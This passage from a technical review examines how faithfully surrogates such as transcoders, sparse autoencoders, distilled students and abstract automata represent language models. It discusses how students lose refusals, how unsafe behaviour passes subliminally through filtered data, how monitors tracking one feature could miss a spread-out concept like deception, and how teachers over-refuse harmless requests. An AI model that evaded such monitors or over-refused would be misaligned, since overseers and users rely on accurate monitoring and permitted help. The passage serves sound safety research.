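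Circuit tracing could miss a mechanism in several ways. Part of the mechanism could be in the 21.7% reconstruction error. Another part could be in the attention steps, since the graphs take the attention weights as given. When Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question, the graph showed that the model had picked the option marked as correct, but not how it had determined which option that was. The graphs also show only active features, so they would normally omit a feature whose suppression allowed the behaviour. In the model's handling of unfamiliar names, for instance, features for "can't answer" are active unless features for a known person suppress them.

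The review suggests that theorists might prove a limit on how much two models' internal calculations can differ for a given reconstruction error. Such a limit would need further assumptions. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a transcoder with zero error on its training data could still have learned a different function, which fails on unfamiliar inputs.

### Features that do not recur

If a feature belongs to the network, researchers should find it again when they train a second sparse autoencoder. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by training autoencoders on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens (words or word fragments) and comparing each with a reference trained on 500 million. The autoencoders trained on less data often came close to the reference in reconstruction and on several standard benchmarks.

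To compare the features, the researchers paired each one with its most similar available counterpart in the reference, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. They counted a feature as recovered if both pairings gave the same counterpart and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. The table gives the results for two types of autoencoder trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google.

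| Training tokens | ReLU: same counterpart | ReLU: recovered | BatchTopK: same counterpart | BatchTopK: recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% | 83.5% | 28.9% |

When a feature's similarity to its counterpart is below the threshold, the two can respond to quite different things. In one pair with medium similarity, the feature from the smallest data set responded to words about cancer, disease and medical research, while its counterpart responded to mathematical expressions and code. In a highly similar pair, both features responded to comparative words, such as those before "than".

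The amount of data may not be the only cause. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier work in which autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points also learned substantially different features. They also cite a finding that the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction and tend to lie in the same small regions of the network's activity each time. On that reading, separate runs find the same regions but divide them into different features. A claim about a region could then be reliable even if a claim about one feature was not.

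The size of the autoencoder also affects which features it learns. Leask and colleagues trained versions with between 768 and 98,304 features on GPT-2. When they inserted features from a larger version into a smaller one, some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller version had been missing information. But other features in the larger versions were combinations of simpler ones. They broke an "Einstein" feature down into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Training for sparsity encourages such combinations, because a blue square can then activate a single "blue square" feature instead of separate features for "blue" and "square". Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives the correct list of features and recommend choosing a size to suit the task.

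Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Larger transcoders also had more specific features. A concept such as deception could likewise be spread across many narrow features, and a researcher who monitored only one of them would miss the rest.

Reproducibility also doesn't prove that a feature is real. The memorizing feature in Olah's example came from repeated data and the sparsity penalty, so other transcoders trained under the same conditions would probably learn it too.

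### Intervening on both models

The main reply to these doubts is to make corresponding changes inside both models and compare their outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends interchange interventions, which replace part of a model's activity on one input with the corresponding activity from another. Suppose that a surrogate calculates $1+2+3$ by first adding 1 and 2. A researcher replaces the intermediate result, 3, with the 9 from a run on $4+5+6$, so the surrogate outputs 12. The researcher then makes the corresponding swap in the original network. If the network also outputs 12, it probably uses an intermediate sum at that location. If it still outputs 6, either it doesn't use an intermediate sum or the researcher has looked in the wrong place. Researchers can also train a surrogate to pass such tests.

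On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in the graph and measured the effect on later features in the original network. The graph's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. They also made the same small changes to the internal activity of the local replacement model and the original network. One layer later, the resulting shifts pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew considerably over the following layers, especially in the size of the shifts.

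The largest transcoders reconstructed the network's activity best, but they matched its responses to these changes slightly less well than smaller transcoders did. A researcher choosing by reconstruction error alone would therefore not have picked the most faithful transcoder.

A successful intervention is good evidence for the mechanism it tests, but how good depends on how the test is run. Ameisen and colleagues' setup almost guarantees that a feature's direct effect on the next one will appear, so the informative result is whether the later effects follow as predicted. They usually changed groups of features together and reported the layer with the strongest effect. To change the model's answer, they often had to push features well below zero, which may put the network into states it never reaches in normal use.

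A failed intervention can also mislead. If switching off a feature changes nothing, a second mechanism in the network may be compensating for it. Successful tests on known circuits, however many, cannot rule out another circuit that the surrogate did not reveal.

These tests also require access to the original network's internal activity, which the developer of a closed model has but an outside auditor usually does not. The auditor can still test what a surrogate implies about which parts of an input affect the answer, for example by deleting the sentence that decided an answer according to the surrogate and checking whether the closed model's answer changes.

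## What a distilled model keeps of its teacher's safety behaviour

A replacement model reuses most of the original network's parts, but a distilled student is a separate network trained to imitate the teacher's outputs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes distillation as a cost-effective way to transfer skills from one model to another. Engineers can rely on a student for safety in two ways. They may study or monitor the teacher through a student that is cheaper to run, in which case the student should fail wherever the teacher fails. Or they may release the student itself, relying on the teacher's safety tests, in which case the student must be at least as safe as the teacher and ideally should not copy its failures.

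### How a student learns

A classifier or language model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible answer or next word, and converts the logits $z$ into probabilities. In distillation, engineers often divide the logits by a temperature $\tau$ first:

$$f_\tau(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{z_y/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/\tau}}$$

Logits of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at $\tau=1$, and 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 at $\tau=4$. The higher temperature gives the less likely answers more influence on the student. Training then minimizes the average of

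$$-\alpha\ln g(y^*\mid x)\;-\;(1-\alpha)\,\tau^2\sum_y f_\tau(y\mid x)\ln g_\tau(y\mid x)$$

where $f$ is the teacher, $g$ the student and $y^*$ the correct answer. If $\alpha$ is 0, the student learns from the teacher alone. At $\tau=1$ this is the same as minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models.

Some closed models don't reveal these probabilities, but anyone who can collect the teacher's replies can still train a student to make each reply $y_f$ more likely by minimizing $-\ln g(y_f\mid x)$. A single reply carries less information than the probabilities. If the teacher refuses a borderline request 60% of the time, one reply shows a refusal or an answer, but not that the case was close. In on-policy distillation, the student generates its own replies and learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to them.

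### Students that could have matched their teachers

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) tested how closely students copy their teachers when $\alpha$ is 0. In an easy case, they trained a small network on 200 handwritten digits and distilled it into a student of the same design. When they used 60,000 digits and enough extra images of handwritten characters for distillation, the student agreed with the teacher on over 99% of test images.

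On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, agreement between student and teacher stayed below 80%, even though the student again had the same design as its teacher and could have matched it perfectly. Adding synthetic images raised agreement but lowered the student's accuracy, so the student lost its initial advantage over the teacher. When the teacher was a more accurate combination of three networks, closer agreement came with slightly higher student accuracy. Even the best training method reached only 86% agreement with a combination of five.

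Much of that agreement had little to do with the particular teacher. Stanton and colleagues also trained students to imitate a different, independently trained teacher, and those students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well, because accurate models get many of the same answers right.

Larger students, a different architecture and more varied data made little difference. The main cause was optimization, since training failed to find weights that reproduced the teacher's predictions even on the training images. In a simplified experiment, a student agreed with its teacher on 79% of its training images after 300 passes through the data and on 83% after 5,000. When the student instead started from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights, agreement rose to nearly 100% with a teacher's share of 37.5%, but not with 25%. This does not solve the problem for a student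 with a different architecture, which cannot start from its teacher's weights.

### Agreement and the benefit of distillation

In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) looked for a link between agreement and performance in language models. They distilled Qwen and Llama models into students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 19 tasks in mathematics, common sense and instruction following. Distillation raised the smallest Qwen student's average mathematics score by 10.4%, but the largest student's by only 0.2%.

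Students that agreed more with their teachers did not perform better. On the eight common-sense tasks, the rank correlations between agreement and performance ranged from −0.32 to 0.21, and none was statistically significant. All six correlations in mathematics were negative, two of them significantly (−0.63 and −0.37). Student size may explain part of this, because larger students tended to agree less with their teachers after distillation even though they usually performed better.

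The students still depended on the teacher's logits. When Ramesh and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to those logits, the mathematics score of a 1.5-billion-parameter student fell by 3.6%. At a standard deviation of 5, a 0.5-billion-parameter student's score fell from 55.9% to 5.9%. These results show that badly corrupted logits harm a student's performance, but not that imitating the teacher more closely improves it.

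Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, did find a strong positive correlation, using a different comparison. For each distilled student, they trained a twin with the same design on the same inputs, but with the true labels instead of the teacher's outputs. They then compared two differences:

$$\text{accuracy}(g_{\text{distilled}})-\text{accuracy}(g_{\text{labels}})\quad\text{and}\quad\text{fidelity}(g_{\text{distilled}})-\text{fidelity}(g_{\text{labels}})$$

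The benefit of distillation was also much larger with less training data. With a tenth of the CIFAR-100 training images, the twin classified 35.4% of test images correctly and the distilled student 60.8%. With the full training set, the figures were 74.4% and 76.5%.

The twin removes the effect of student size, but part of the correlation is still arithmetic, because a student's accuracy limits how often it can agree with its teacher. The teacher was right on about 74% of images, so a student that is right on 35% can agree with it on at most 61%, while a student that is right on 61% can agree on up to 86%. Any change that made the student more accurate would have raised this limit. Comparing the distilled student with a student of another teacher, as Stanton and colleagues did, would help separate imitation from general improvement.

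These correlations concern accuracy on ordinary tasks, so they don't show whether a student still refuses dangerous requests. Such requests may be so rare in ordinary use that a student could lose every refusal while barely lowering its average fidelity.

### Refusals after training on harmless data

Many students are language models that were safety-trained before distillation. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled larger models into three such students. They used a standard dataset of harmless instructions and gave equal weight to the teacher's probabilities and the dataset's own answers. The table shows how often the students complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark.

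| Student | Before | Trained on the same data without a teacher | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 (3 billion) | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% |

All three became better at following ordinary instructions, so an engineer who checked only that score would have seen an improvement. The middle column shows how much safety the students lose through further training alone. For Qwen, further training accounts for the whole increase. On SORRY-Bench, Gemma's rate rose from 16.0% to 51.4% with a teacher and to 53.2% without one. On HarmBench, however, distillation did considerably more damage to Llama than ordinary training did.

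### Refusals after training on harmful requests

In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding harmful requests and the teacher's refusals to the training data would solve the problem. They used about 28,000 such requests in ten languages. The teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the requests in a separate test.

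| Student | Unsafe answers before | After distillation | After distillation on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 (8 billion) | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Llama's increase after full distillation was small enough to be chance, but Qwen's and Gemma's were not. The researchers suspected that the increases came from the teacher's more careful replies, which discussed a sensitive subject without giving dangerous help and made up about a third of the data. A student that copies the wording of such replies may learn to engage with the subject without learning where the teacher stops. When the researchers kept only simple refusals, Llama and Qwen became safer than they had been at the start, but Gemma did not. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 4 to 9 points in this version.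 A student trained this way might also refuse too much, so it needs testing on harmless requests.

A low rate of unsafe answers before distillation can also be misleading. The original Qwen model appeared safe in Swahili partly because it often couldn't answer, giving unintelligible or irrelevant replies to 87% of the requests. After distillation its Swahili was more coherent, and more of its answers were unsafe.

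### Three explanations for an unsafe student

A student may answer harmful requests because it never learned to refuse them, because it lost its earlier safety training and went back to behaving like the pretrained base model, or because its teacher answered them too. An engineer can start to tell these cases apart by giving the same requests to the student's starting model and to the teacher.

| Explanation | Starting model | Teacher | Further check |
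|---|---|---|---|
| The student never learned to refuse | Answers | Refuses | Count the refusals in the distillation data |
| The base model's behaviour returned | Refuses | Refuses | Train the starting model on the same data without a teacher, and compare the student with the base model |
| The teacher lacked the behaviour | Either | Answers | Distil the same starting model from a safer teacher |

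Internal measurements can add evidence that a model has lost the effects of earlier training. Budathoki and colleagues subtracted a model's average internal activity on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones to get a direction associated with refusal. The cosine similarity between the students' directions before and after ordinary distillation was only 0.53 to 0.75. This is consistent with a loss of the original safety training, but only a comparison with the pretrained model could show that the students had returned to its behaviour.

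DeepSeek's R1 family shows why the starting model matters. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), R1 received safety training on 106,000 labelled prompts. Its students learned from about 800,000 of its outputs, with no documented safety training of their own. In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) compared each of the six students with the instruction-trained model they took to be its starting point. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* lists versions without instruction training as the starting points for two of the students. If so, those two may never have had the refusals they seem to have lost in that comparison.

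On average, the six comparison models refused 60.7% of risky questions in Chinese and the students refused 59.4%. R1 refused about 67.6%, calculated from the paper's averages with and without R1. The students were therefore no closer to their teacher on refusals than the comparison models were. Distillation did reduce harmful replies, from 5.6% in the comparison models to 3.1% in the students, compared with about 0.7% for R1.

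Changes in individual risk categories can be much larger than these averages. One student's overall accuracy in identifying risky content fell from 70.0% to 66.5%, but its accuracy on discrimination fell from 61.5% to 36.1%. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) also found that results depend on the type of risk. Distilled reasoning models produced stereotyped content on 10.5% of ordinary prompts, compared with 4.9% for instruction-trained models, but leaked private information less often. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) recommends testing each category separately, because similar wording does not show that a student has kept its teacher's safety behaviour.

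*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the largest R1 student alongside its teacher and its starting model, Llama 3.3. The table gives the share of safe responses to harmful requests.

| Type of request | Llama 3.3 (starting model) | R1 (teacher) | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches of laws and company policies | 52.9% | 51.6% | 46.0% |
| Help with cyberattacks | 27.1% | 7.4% | 22.3% |
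| Misuse of a tool that runs code | 70.4% | 49.6% | 43.2% |
| Phishing conversations | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In the first row, the student is less safe than both other models, so a weakness copied from the teacher probably doesn't fully explain the result. The student had probably also lost some of Llama's safety training. On cyberattacks, the teacher was far worse than the student. The student was within 4.8 points of its starting model, a gap that could be chance with 377 requests. Either a copied weakness or lost safety training could explain the third row, and only another distillation with a safer teacher could show which. None of the models was very safe on phishing, so there was little safety to lose.

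An estimate of R1's safety based on this student would have been roughly right about policy breaches but would have greatly understated how readily R1 helps with cyberattacks.

A teacher can also pass unsafe behaviour to its student through data that looks harmless. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), researchers gave teachers unsafe habits, then trained student agents on filtered data from those teachers. The students' unsafe behaviour rose by 34.3 percentage points in one setting. In another, it was 20.0 points higher than in a control group trained on data of the same format. Results varied widely between training runs. The students' scores on three ordinary benchmarks stayed within 3 points of the baseline. Neither those scores nor reading the training data would have revealed the problem, but testing the teacher directly might have.

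### Confidence and robustness

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, for example if it is right on about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. Calibration matters for safety when a system passes uncertain cases to a person. Stanton and colleagues found that when they distilled combinations of networks, the student with the highest fidelity was always the best calibrated, even when another student was more accurate.

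Distillation works less well when the teacher is overconfident. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) describes a teacher that was 74.5% confident on average but only 44.7% accurate. Standard distillation produced a student that was 48% confident and 26.6% accurate. The researchers then trained a small classifier on the teacher's internal activity and used the classifier's probabilities as targets for a new student, which was 35.5% confident and 29.4% accurate. Simpler corrections include softening the teacher's probabilities with a temperature, as in *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation* (2025), and training on blended images, which partly corrected an overconfident teacher in *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026).

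Someone who wants to study the teacher needs a different kind of calibration, in which the student's confidence matches how often it correctly predicts the teacher's most likely next word. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), language models trained only on that word were calibrated in this way, but students trained on the teacher's full probabilities were not. Training only on the most likely word could therefore be better for a monitor that has to estimate when it is likely to disagree with the teacher. A single student may still be unrepresentative, because *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) found that students distilled separately from the same teacher vary considerably.

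Matching a teacher's outputs may be the wrong way to transfer robustness, meaning resistance to small changes in the input. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports that image classifiers with provable robustness did better when they learned from the teacher's internal features than when they matched its output logits.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is further safety training after distillation. Zhang, Lei and colleagues trained the R1 students on about 50,000 examples that mixed safety instructions with step-by-step reasoning. The average refusal rate rose from 59.4% to 66.9%, and harmful replies fell from 3.1% to 1.6%. Reasoning scores changed little, and the largest drop was 4.1 points on programming problems.

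Changing the format of the training data can prevent part of the loss. Budathoki and colleagues removed the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply during distillation, but kept them in testing. Qwen's rate of compliance on HarmBench then stayed at 17.8%, while Llama's still rose from 12.2% to 29.8%. All three students also gained less in ordinary usefulness. When the researchers kept the markers for only the teacher or only the student, Llama's rate was between 11.4% and 13.4%.

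The source of the safety examples also affects both safety and reasoning. *ThinkSafe* (2026) has each model write its own refusals for training, which preserves its reasoning ability. Examples from a different family of models sometimes improved safety, in one case by 25.3%, but consistently reduced reasoning performance.

A student that copies an overcautious teacher too closely can also learn to refuse harmless requests. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) mentions a teacher that refused 32% of harmless requests with one prompt format, while its student refused only 10%. Greater fidelity would have made that student less useful. *SafeSteer* (2026) avoids this problem with on-policy distillation. It reports that its teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but the students learned to refuse harmful requests without this over-refusal.

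Extra training that makes a student safer to release can also make it less representative of its teacher. After such training, the R1 students identified risky content with an average accuracy of 83.1%, compared with about 71.4% for the original R1. Anyone using them as surrogates for R1 would have overestimated its accuracy by nearly 12 percentage points.

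## Which quality measures predict detection and explanation performance

An engineer building an abstract model has to choose among hundreds of possible versions, and sparse autoencoders involve similar choices. A quality score would help most with these choices, provided that versions with better scores also do the job better. To test this, researchers have to build many surrogates, score them and measure how well each performs.

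### Abstract models as detectors

Song, Xie and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test of this kind in *LUNA*. They built abstract models of three open language models with 7 or 13 billion parameters (Alpaca, Llama 2 and Code Llama). They then used the abstract models to detect unusual input (sentences rewritten in a Shakespearean style), adversarial input (text with words altered to cause mistakes) and false answers, including faulty computer code.

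For each token, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model produces 131,072 internal numbers (4,096 in each of 32 layers). Song and colleagues compressed these to between 3 and 2,048 numbers by keeping the directions with the most variation. They then grouped the compressed states, either by dividing each direction into equal intervals to form a grid or with a clustering algorithm. They built a Markov chain from the observed transitions between groups or, in some versions, a hidden Markov model, which adds a layer of inferred states. Varying these choices gave 180 settings.

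The false-answer detector gives each abstract state a value, which is the average truthfulness of the earlier answers that passed through it. It scores a new answer by averaging the values of its states. In one example, the model was asked whether water vapour or air is denser, and it wrongly chose water vapour. The answer passed through states with values such as 0.12, 0.23, 0.01 and 0.15, and its average was 0.04, so the detector flagged it. The state with the value 0.01 came at the word "denser", where the answer goes wrong.

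For unusual and adversarial inputs, the score is the average probability of the transitions between states. A Shakespearean sentence scored 0.34 and an ordinary one 0.78.

The table shows the detectors' ROC AUC, which is the chance that a detector ranks a random faulty case as more suspicious than a random normal one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Task | Language model | Settings included | Mean AUC | Best AUC |
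|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual style | Alpaca | 51% | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Unusual style | Llama 2 | 50% | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Adversarial input | Alpaca | 51% | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Adversarial input | Llama 2 | 51% | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| False answers (TruthfulQA) | Alpaca | 20% | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| False answers (TruthfulQA) | Llama 2 | 33% | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Faulty code (HumanEval) | Code Llama | 64% | 0.69 | 0.90 |
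| Faulty code (MBPP) | Code Llama | 49% | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Wrong code summaries (CodeSearchNet) | Code Llama | 36% | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Wrong code summaries (TL-CodeSum) | Code Llama | 35% | 0.70 | 0.74 |

These figures overstate the method's performance. They include only the settings in which transition probabilities differed significantly between normal and abnormal cases, so an engineer who picked a setting at random would probably do worse than the mean. The best AUC was selected from many results, so some of its lead over the others may be luck. The 0.90 also comes from a data set with only 164 problems.

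Song and colleagues then calculated how twelve quality measures correlated with AUC across the settings. The table gives the range and median of the correlation for six of these measures over the ten combinations of task and language model.

| Measure | What it captures | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succinctness | Number of abstract states relative to original ones (granularity) | −0.38 to 0.48 | 0.16 |
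| Coverage | Share of states in new texts that the abstract model lacks | −0.33 to 0.42 | −0.04 |
| Sensitivity | Share of states that change group after a small disturbance (stability) | −0.09 to 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Sink states | States that the abstract model can never leave | −0.20 to 0.64 | 0.22 |
| Perplexity | Fit to the network's sequences of states | −0.08 to 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Semantic preciseness | Match between the states' values and the true ones | 0.81 to 1.00 | 0.96 |

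Stability had almost no linear relation to detection on any task. Succinctness correlated negatively with detection for unusual and adversarial inputs, but positively on all four coding tasks, at between 0.30 and 0.48. Lower raw values are better for the first three measures, and Song and colleagues convert scores to ranks in some of their analyses, so it is hard to tell whether a positive correlation means that detection was better with more states or with fewer. Either way, a rule based on succinctness that worked for code would have been wrong for adversarial inputs to Alpaca.

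### Measures that use the task's own failures

Semantic preciseness predicts detection performance very well, largely because of how the two are defined. The detector for false answers scores an answer by the values of its states, and preciseness measures how well those values match the truth, so a setting with a better match tends to rank true answers above false ones. For two of the ten combinations, the correlation rounded to 1.00, which suggests that preciseness and AUC were measuring nearly the same thing. The exact calculation is unclear, because the appendix defines preciseness as an average error but treats higher values as better. An engineer with enough labelled answers to calculate preciseness could calculate the AUC directly.

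Perplexity has a similar problem, although it seems at first to measure only how well the abstract model fits the network. If $p_1,\dots,p_N$ are the probabilities of the transitions in a text, then

$$\ln(\text{perplexity})=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

Song and colleagues calculate this number for normal and abnormal texts and use the divergence between the two groups as the quality measure, so the measure requires examples of the failures that the detector is meant to find. For unusual and adversarial inputs, the detector's score is the average of the same $p_i$. A high value of the measure then means that normal and abnormal texts already differ in almost exactly the quantity that the detector uses. This probably explains the correlations of 0.90 for both tasks with Llama 2. For false answers, where the detector uses the states' values instead, the correlation with Llama 2 was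 0.63. The pattern isn't perfect, since the correlations for unusual and adversarial inputs to Alpaca were both only 0.46.

The measures in the table that need no abnormal examples are succinctness, coverage, sensitivity and sink states, and none of them predicted detection consistently.

Song and colleagues also combined four measures, including preciseness and perplexity, to choose a setting. On all four coding tasks, this method picked a setting with the highest AUC. But they had selected the four measures because they correlated with AUC on the same data, so the result doesn't show that the method would work on a new task. For TruthfulQA with Llama 2, the method picked a setting with an AUC of 0.65. They describe this setting as one of the five best, but the fifth-best in their list scored 0.68.

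One of the printed rank correlations is −1.23, but a rank correlation cannot be below −1. It belongs to a measure omitted from the table above and does not affect the broad pattern, but it is a reason not to rely on small differences between the figures. The language models also date from 2023, so the AUCs are weak evidence of how well abstract models would work on current language models.

### Choosing the number of states

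Granularity affects AUC, even though succinctness correlates only weakly with it. In a separate experiment, Song and colleagues varied the number of states over a much wider range. With clustering, AUC rose quickly, peaked at around 1,000 states and then fell. With a grid, it rose to a peak and then dropped rapidly to 0.5. A correlation coefficient measures how closely the results follow a straight line, so it can be close to zero when both very coarse and very fine models do badly.

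The fall at the fine end is probably due to a shortage of data. A grid with 30 intervals in each of five directions has 24.3 million cells. If the engineer has recorded 100,000 steps of the network, more than 99% of those cells are empty, and a new text will often pass through cells that have no value.

A very coarse model can also make a predictable network look random. Suppose that a network's internal state is a single number that cycles through 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. An automaton with four intervals, one for each value, follows the same fixed cycle. Splitting the range at 0.5 instead gives an automaton with two states, "low" and "high". From "low", the network goes to "low" half the time (0.1 to 0.4) and to "high" half the time (0.4 to 0.6), and the same is true in reverse from "high". These frequencies are correct, but the placement of the boundary makes each step look like a coin toss.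 The two-state automaton therefore gives a one-in-four chance of staying "low" for two more steps after any "low" step, which the network never does.

The grouping method also mattered across the 180 settings. Grids did relatively well on unusual and adversarial inputs, where the detector uses transitions, while clustering usually covered new texts better. The simple Markov chain outperformed the hidden Markov model on every task. Compressing a layer to ten directions worked about as well as using all 4,096 or 5,120 of its numbers.

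### Fidelity and detection in recurrent networks

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019) measured both detection and fidelity in *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction*. Fidelity is how often an abstract model gives the same answer as its network, which Song and colleagues did not measure. The networks in the 2019 study classified film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers grouped each network's internal states into 2 to 10 clusters and recorded the sequence of clusters for each review. They then arranged these sequences in a tree and merged branches whose continuations had similar probabilities, which produced a probabilistic automaton. The user sets a fidelity target, and the algorithm adds clusters until it reaches the target or runs out of time.

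Fidelity rose from 64% to 89% on Rotten Tomatoes reviews and from 62% to 96% on IMDB reviews, compared with an earlier clustering method that kept only the most frequent transitions. But the automaton's input is the sequence of clusters rather than the review text, so someone has to run the network first. The network's last internal state determines its answer, so a good clustering of the states already contains much of that answer. This makes high fidelity easier to reach than with a surrogate that works from the text alone.

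The researchers used the automaton to detect adversarial reviews, which an attacker changes just enough to reverse the network's answer. If $y$ is the network's answer to a review $x$, the detector calculates

$$T(x)=\frac{\Pr[\text{automaton reaches } y]}{\Pr[\text{automaton reaches any other answer}]}$$

and flags the review if $T$ is low. For one ordinary review that the network classified as positive, the automaton gave "positive" a probability of 0.846 and "negative" 0.154, so $T$ was 5.5. An altered review should be closer to the boundary and have a lower ratio. The table gives the results for one of the two types of network, tested on 1,000 original and 1,000 altered reviews from each source.

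| Clusters | Rotten Tomatoes: states | Rotten Tomatoes: AUC | IMDB: states | IMDB: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0.679 | 5 | 0.701 |
| 4 | 11 | 0.780 | 46 | 0.876 |
| 6 | 18 | 0.818 | 46 | 0.916 |
| 8 | 12 | 0.841 | 567 | 0.932 |
| 10 | 48 | 0.846 | 1,505 | 0.923 |

Two clusters were clearly too few. With more than two, the size of the automaton predicted detection performance poorly. On IMDB, detection improved between four and six clusters while the number of states stayed at 46, and detection became slightly worse when the number of states rose from 567 to 1,505. In the property-directed verification experiments, small automata also revealed more mistakes than large ones, partly because they were quicker to extract.

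Dong and colleagues report that AUC had "no clear correspondence" with the automaton's fidelity or accuracy, and they left the reason for future work. One likely reason is that fidelity and accuracy measure only whether labels match, whereas $T$ depends on the probability the automaton gives an answer. $T$ is about 1 when that probability is 0.51 and 99 when it is 0.99, even though the label is the same.

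The study did not compare the automaton with a detector that uses the network's own confidence. That confidence should also be lower near the boundary, so it isn't clear how much the automaton adds.

### Sparse autoencoders compared with simple probes

Comparisons of this kind have been unfavourable to sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's internal activity as a small number of active features. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested them on probing, in which a small classifier uses a network's internal activity to determine something about the input, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. Song and colleagues discuss two methods that work directly on internal activity, including a probe for truthfulness, but do not compare these methods' detection scores with those of the abstract models.

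Kantamneni and colleagues assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks for Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. To build a probe from an autoencoder, they picked the features whose average activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, usually 16 or 128 of them, and fitted a logistic regression. They compared these probes with others trained on the model's raw activity, using methods including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks.

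To test whether autoencoder probes improve on standard probes alone, the researchers chose the best method for each task on validation data and measured its AUC on separate test data, first with only the standard probes available and then with the autoencoder probes added. With plenty of training data, they chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average AUC fell slightly. Adding autoencoder probes also gave no meaningful average improvement when training examples were scarce or one answer was much rarer than the other. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, autoencoder probes did no better when some training labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test inputs were of a new kind.

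A well-labelled feature can mislead on new inputs. In a task to recognize sentences containing the phrase "living room", one feature had an AUC of 0.99. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate for the English text that had produced it. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the feature's AUC fell to 0.64 because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

Earlier work at Anthropic found a slight advantage for autoencoder probes. Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced this by letting the autoencoder probe use the whole text while the standard probe used only the last token. This raised the share of tasks that the autoencoder probe won from 2.2% to 19.6%. When they gave the standard probe a good way to use the whole text too, the share fell to 8.7%.

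In these experiments, the total number of features in the autoencoder, from about 16,000 to a million, made little difference to the probes. Probes performed better when the autoencoder had more features active at once, or when the probe itself used more features. Both changes make the probe harder to interpret, so an engineer has to give up some detection performance to get a simpler explanation.

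Newer designs did not clearly help either. Across eight designs released between October 2023 and December 2024, probing performance rose slightly over time, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. Much of the research in that period aimed at more accurate reconstruction.

The features were more useful for finding things to investigate. One feature responded to ungrammatical sentences, and it often didn't match the labels in a standard data set on grammar. Many of the labels turned out to be wrong. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, the majority vote of three language models differed from the label 25% of the time. On the disputed sentences, the feature did considerably better than logistic regression. But logistic regression had also pointed to many of the wrong labels, so the researchers could have discovered the problem without an autoencoder.

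### Checking the benchmarks themselves

Developers of sparse autoencoders need scores that reflect small differences in quality between designs. Many use SAEBench, a collection of tests that includes sparse probing. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked six of its tests of overall quality and found serious problems with two.

The first, spurious correlation removal (SCR), starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is a man. It then removes the autoencoder features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. The second, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), removes the features most important for recognizing one class, such as one profession, and measures whether this damages the classifier for that class more than the classifiers for other classes.

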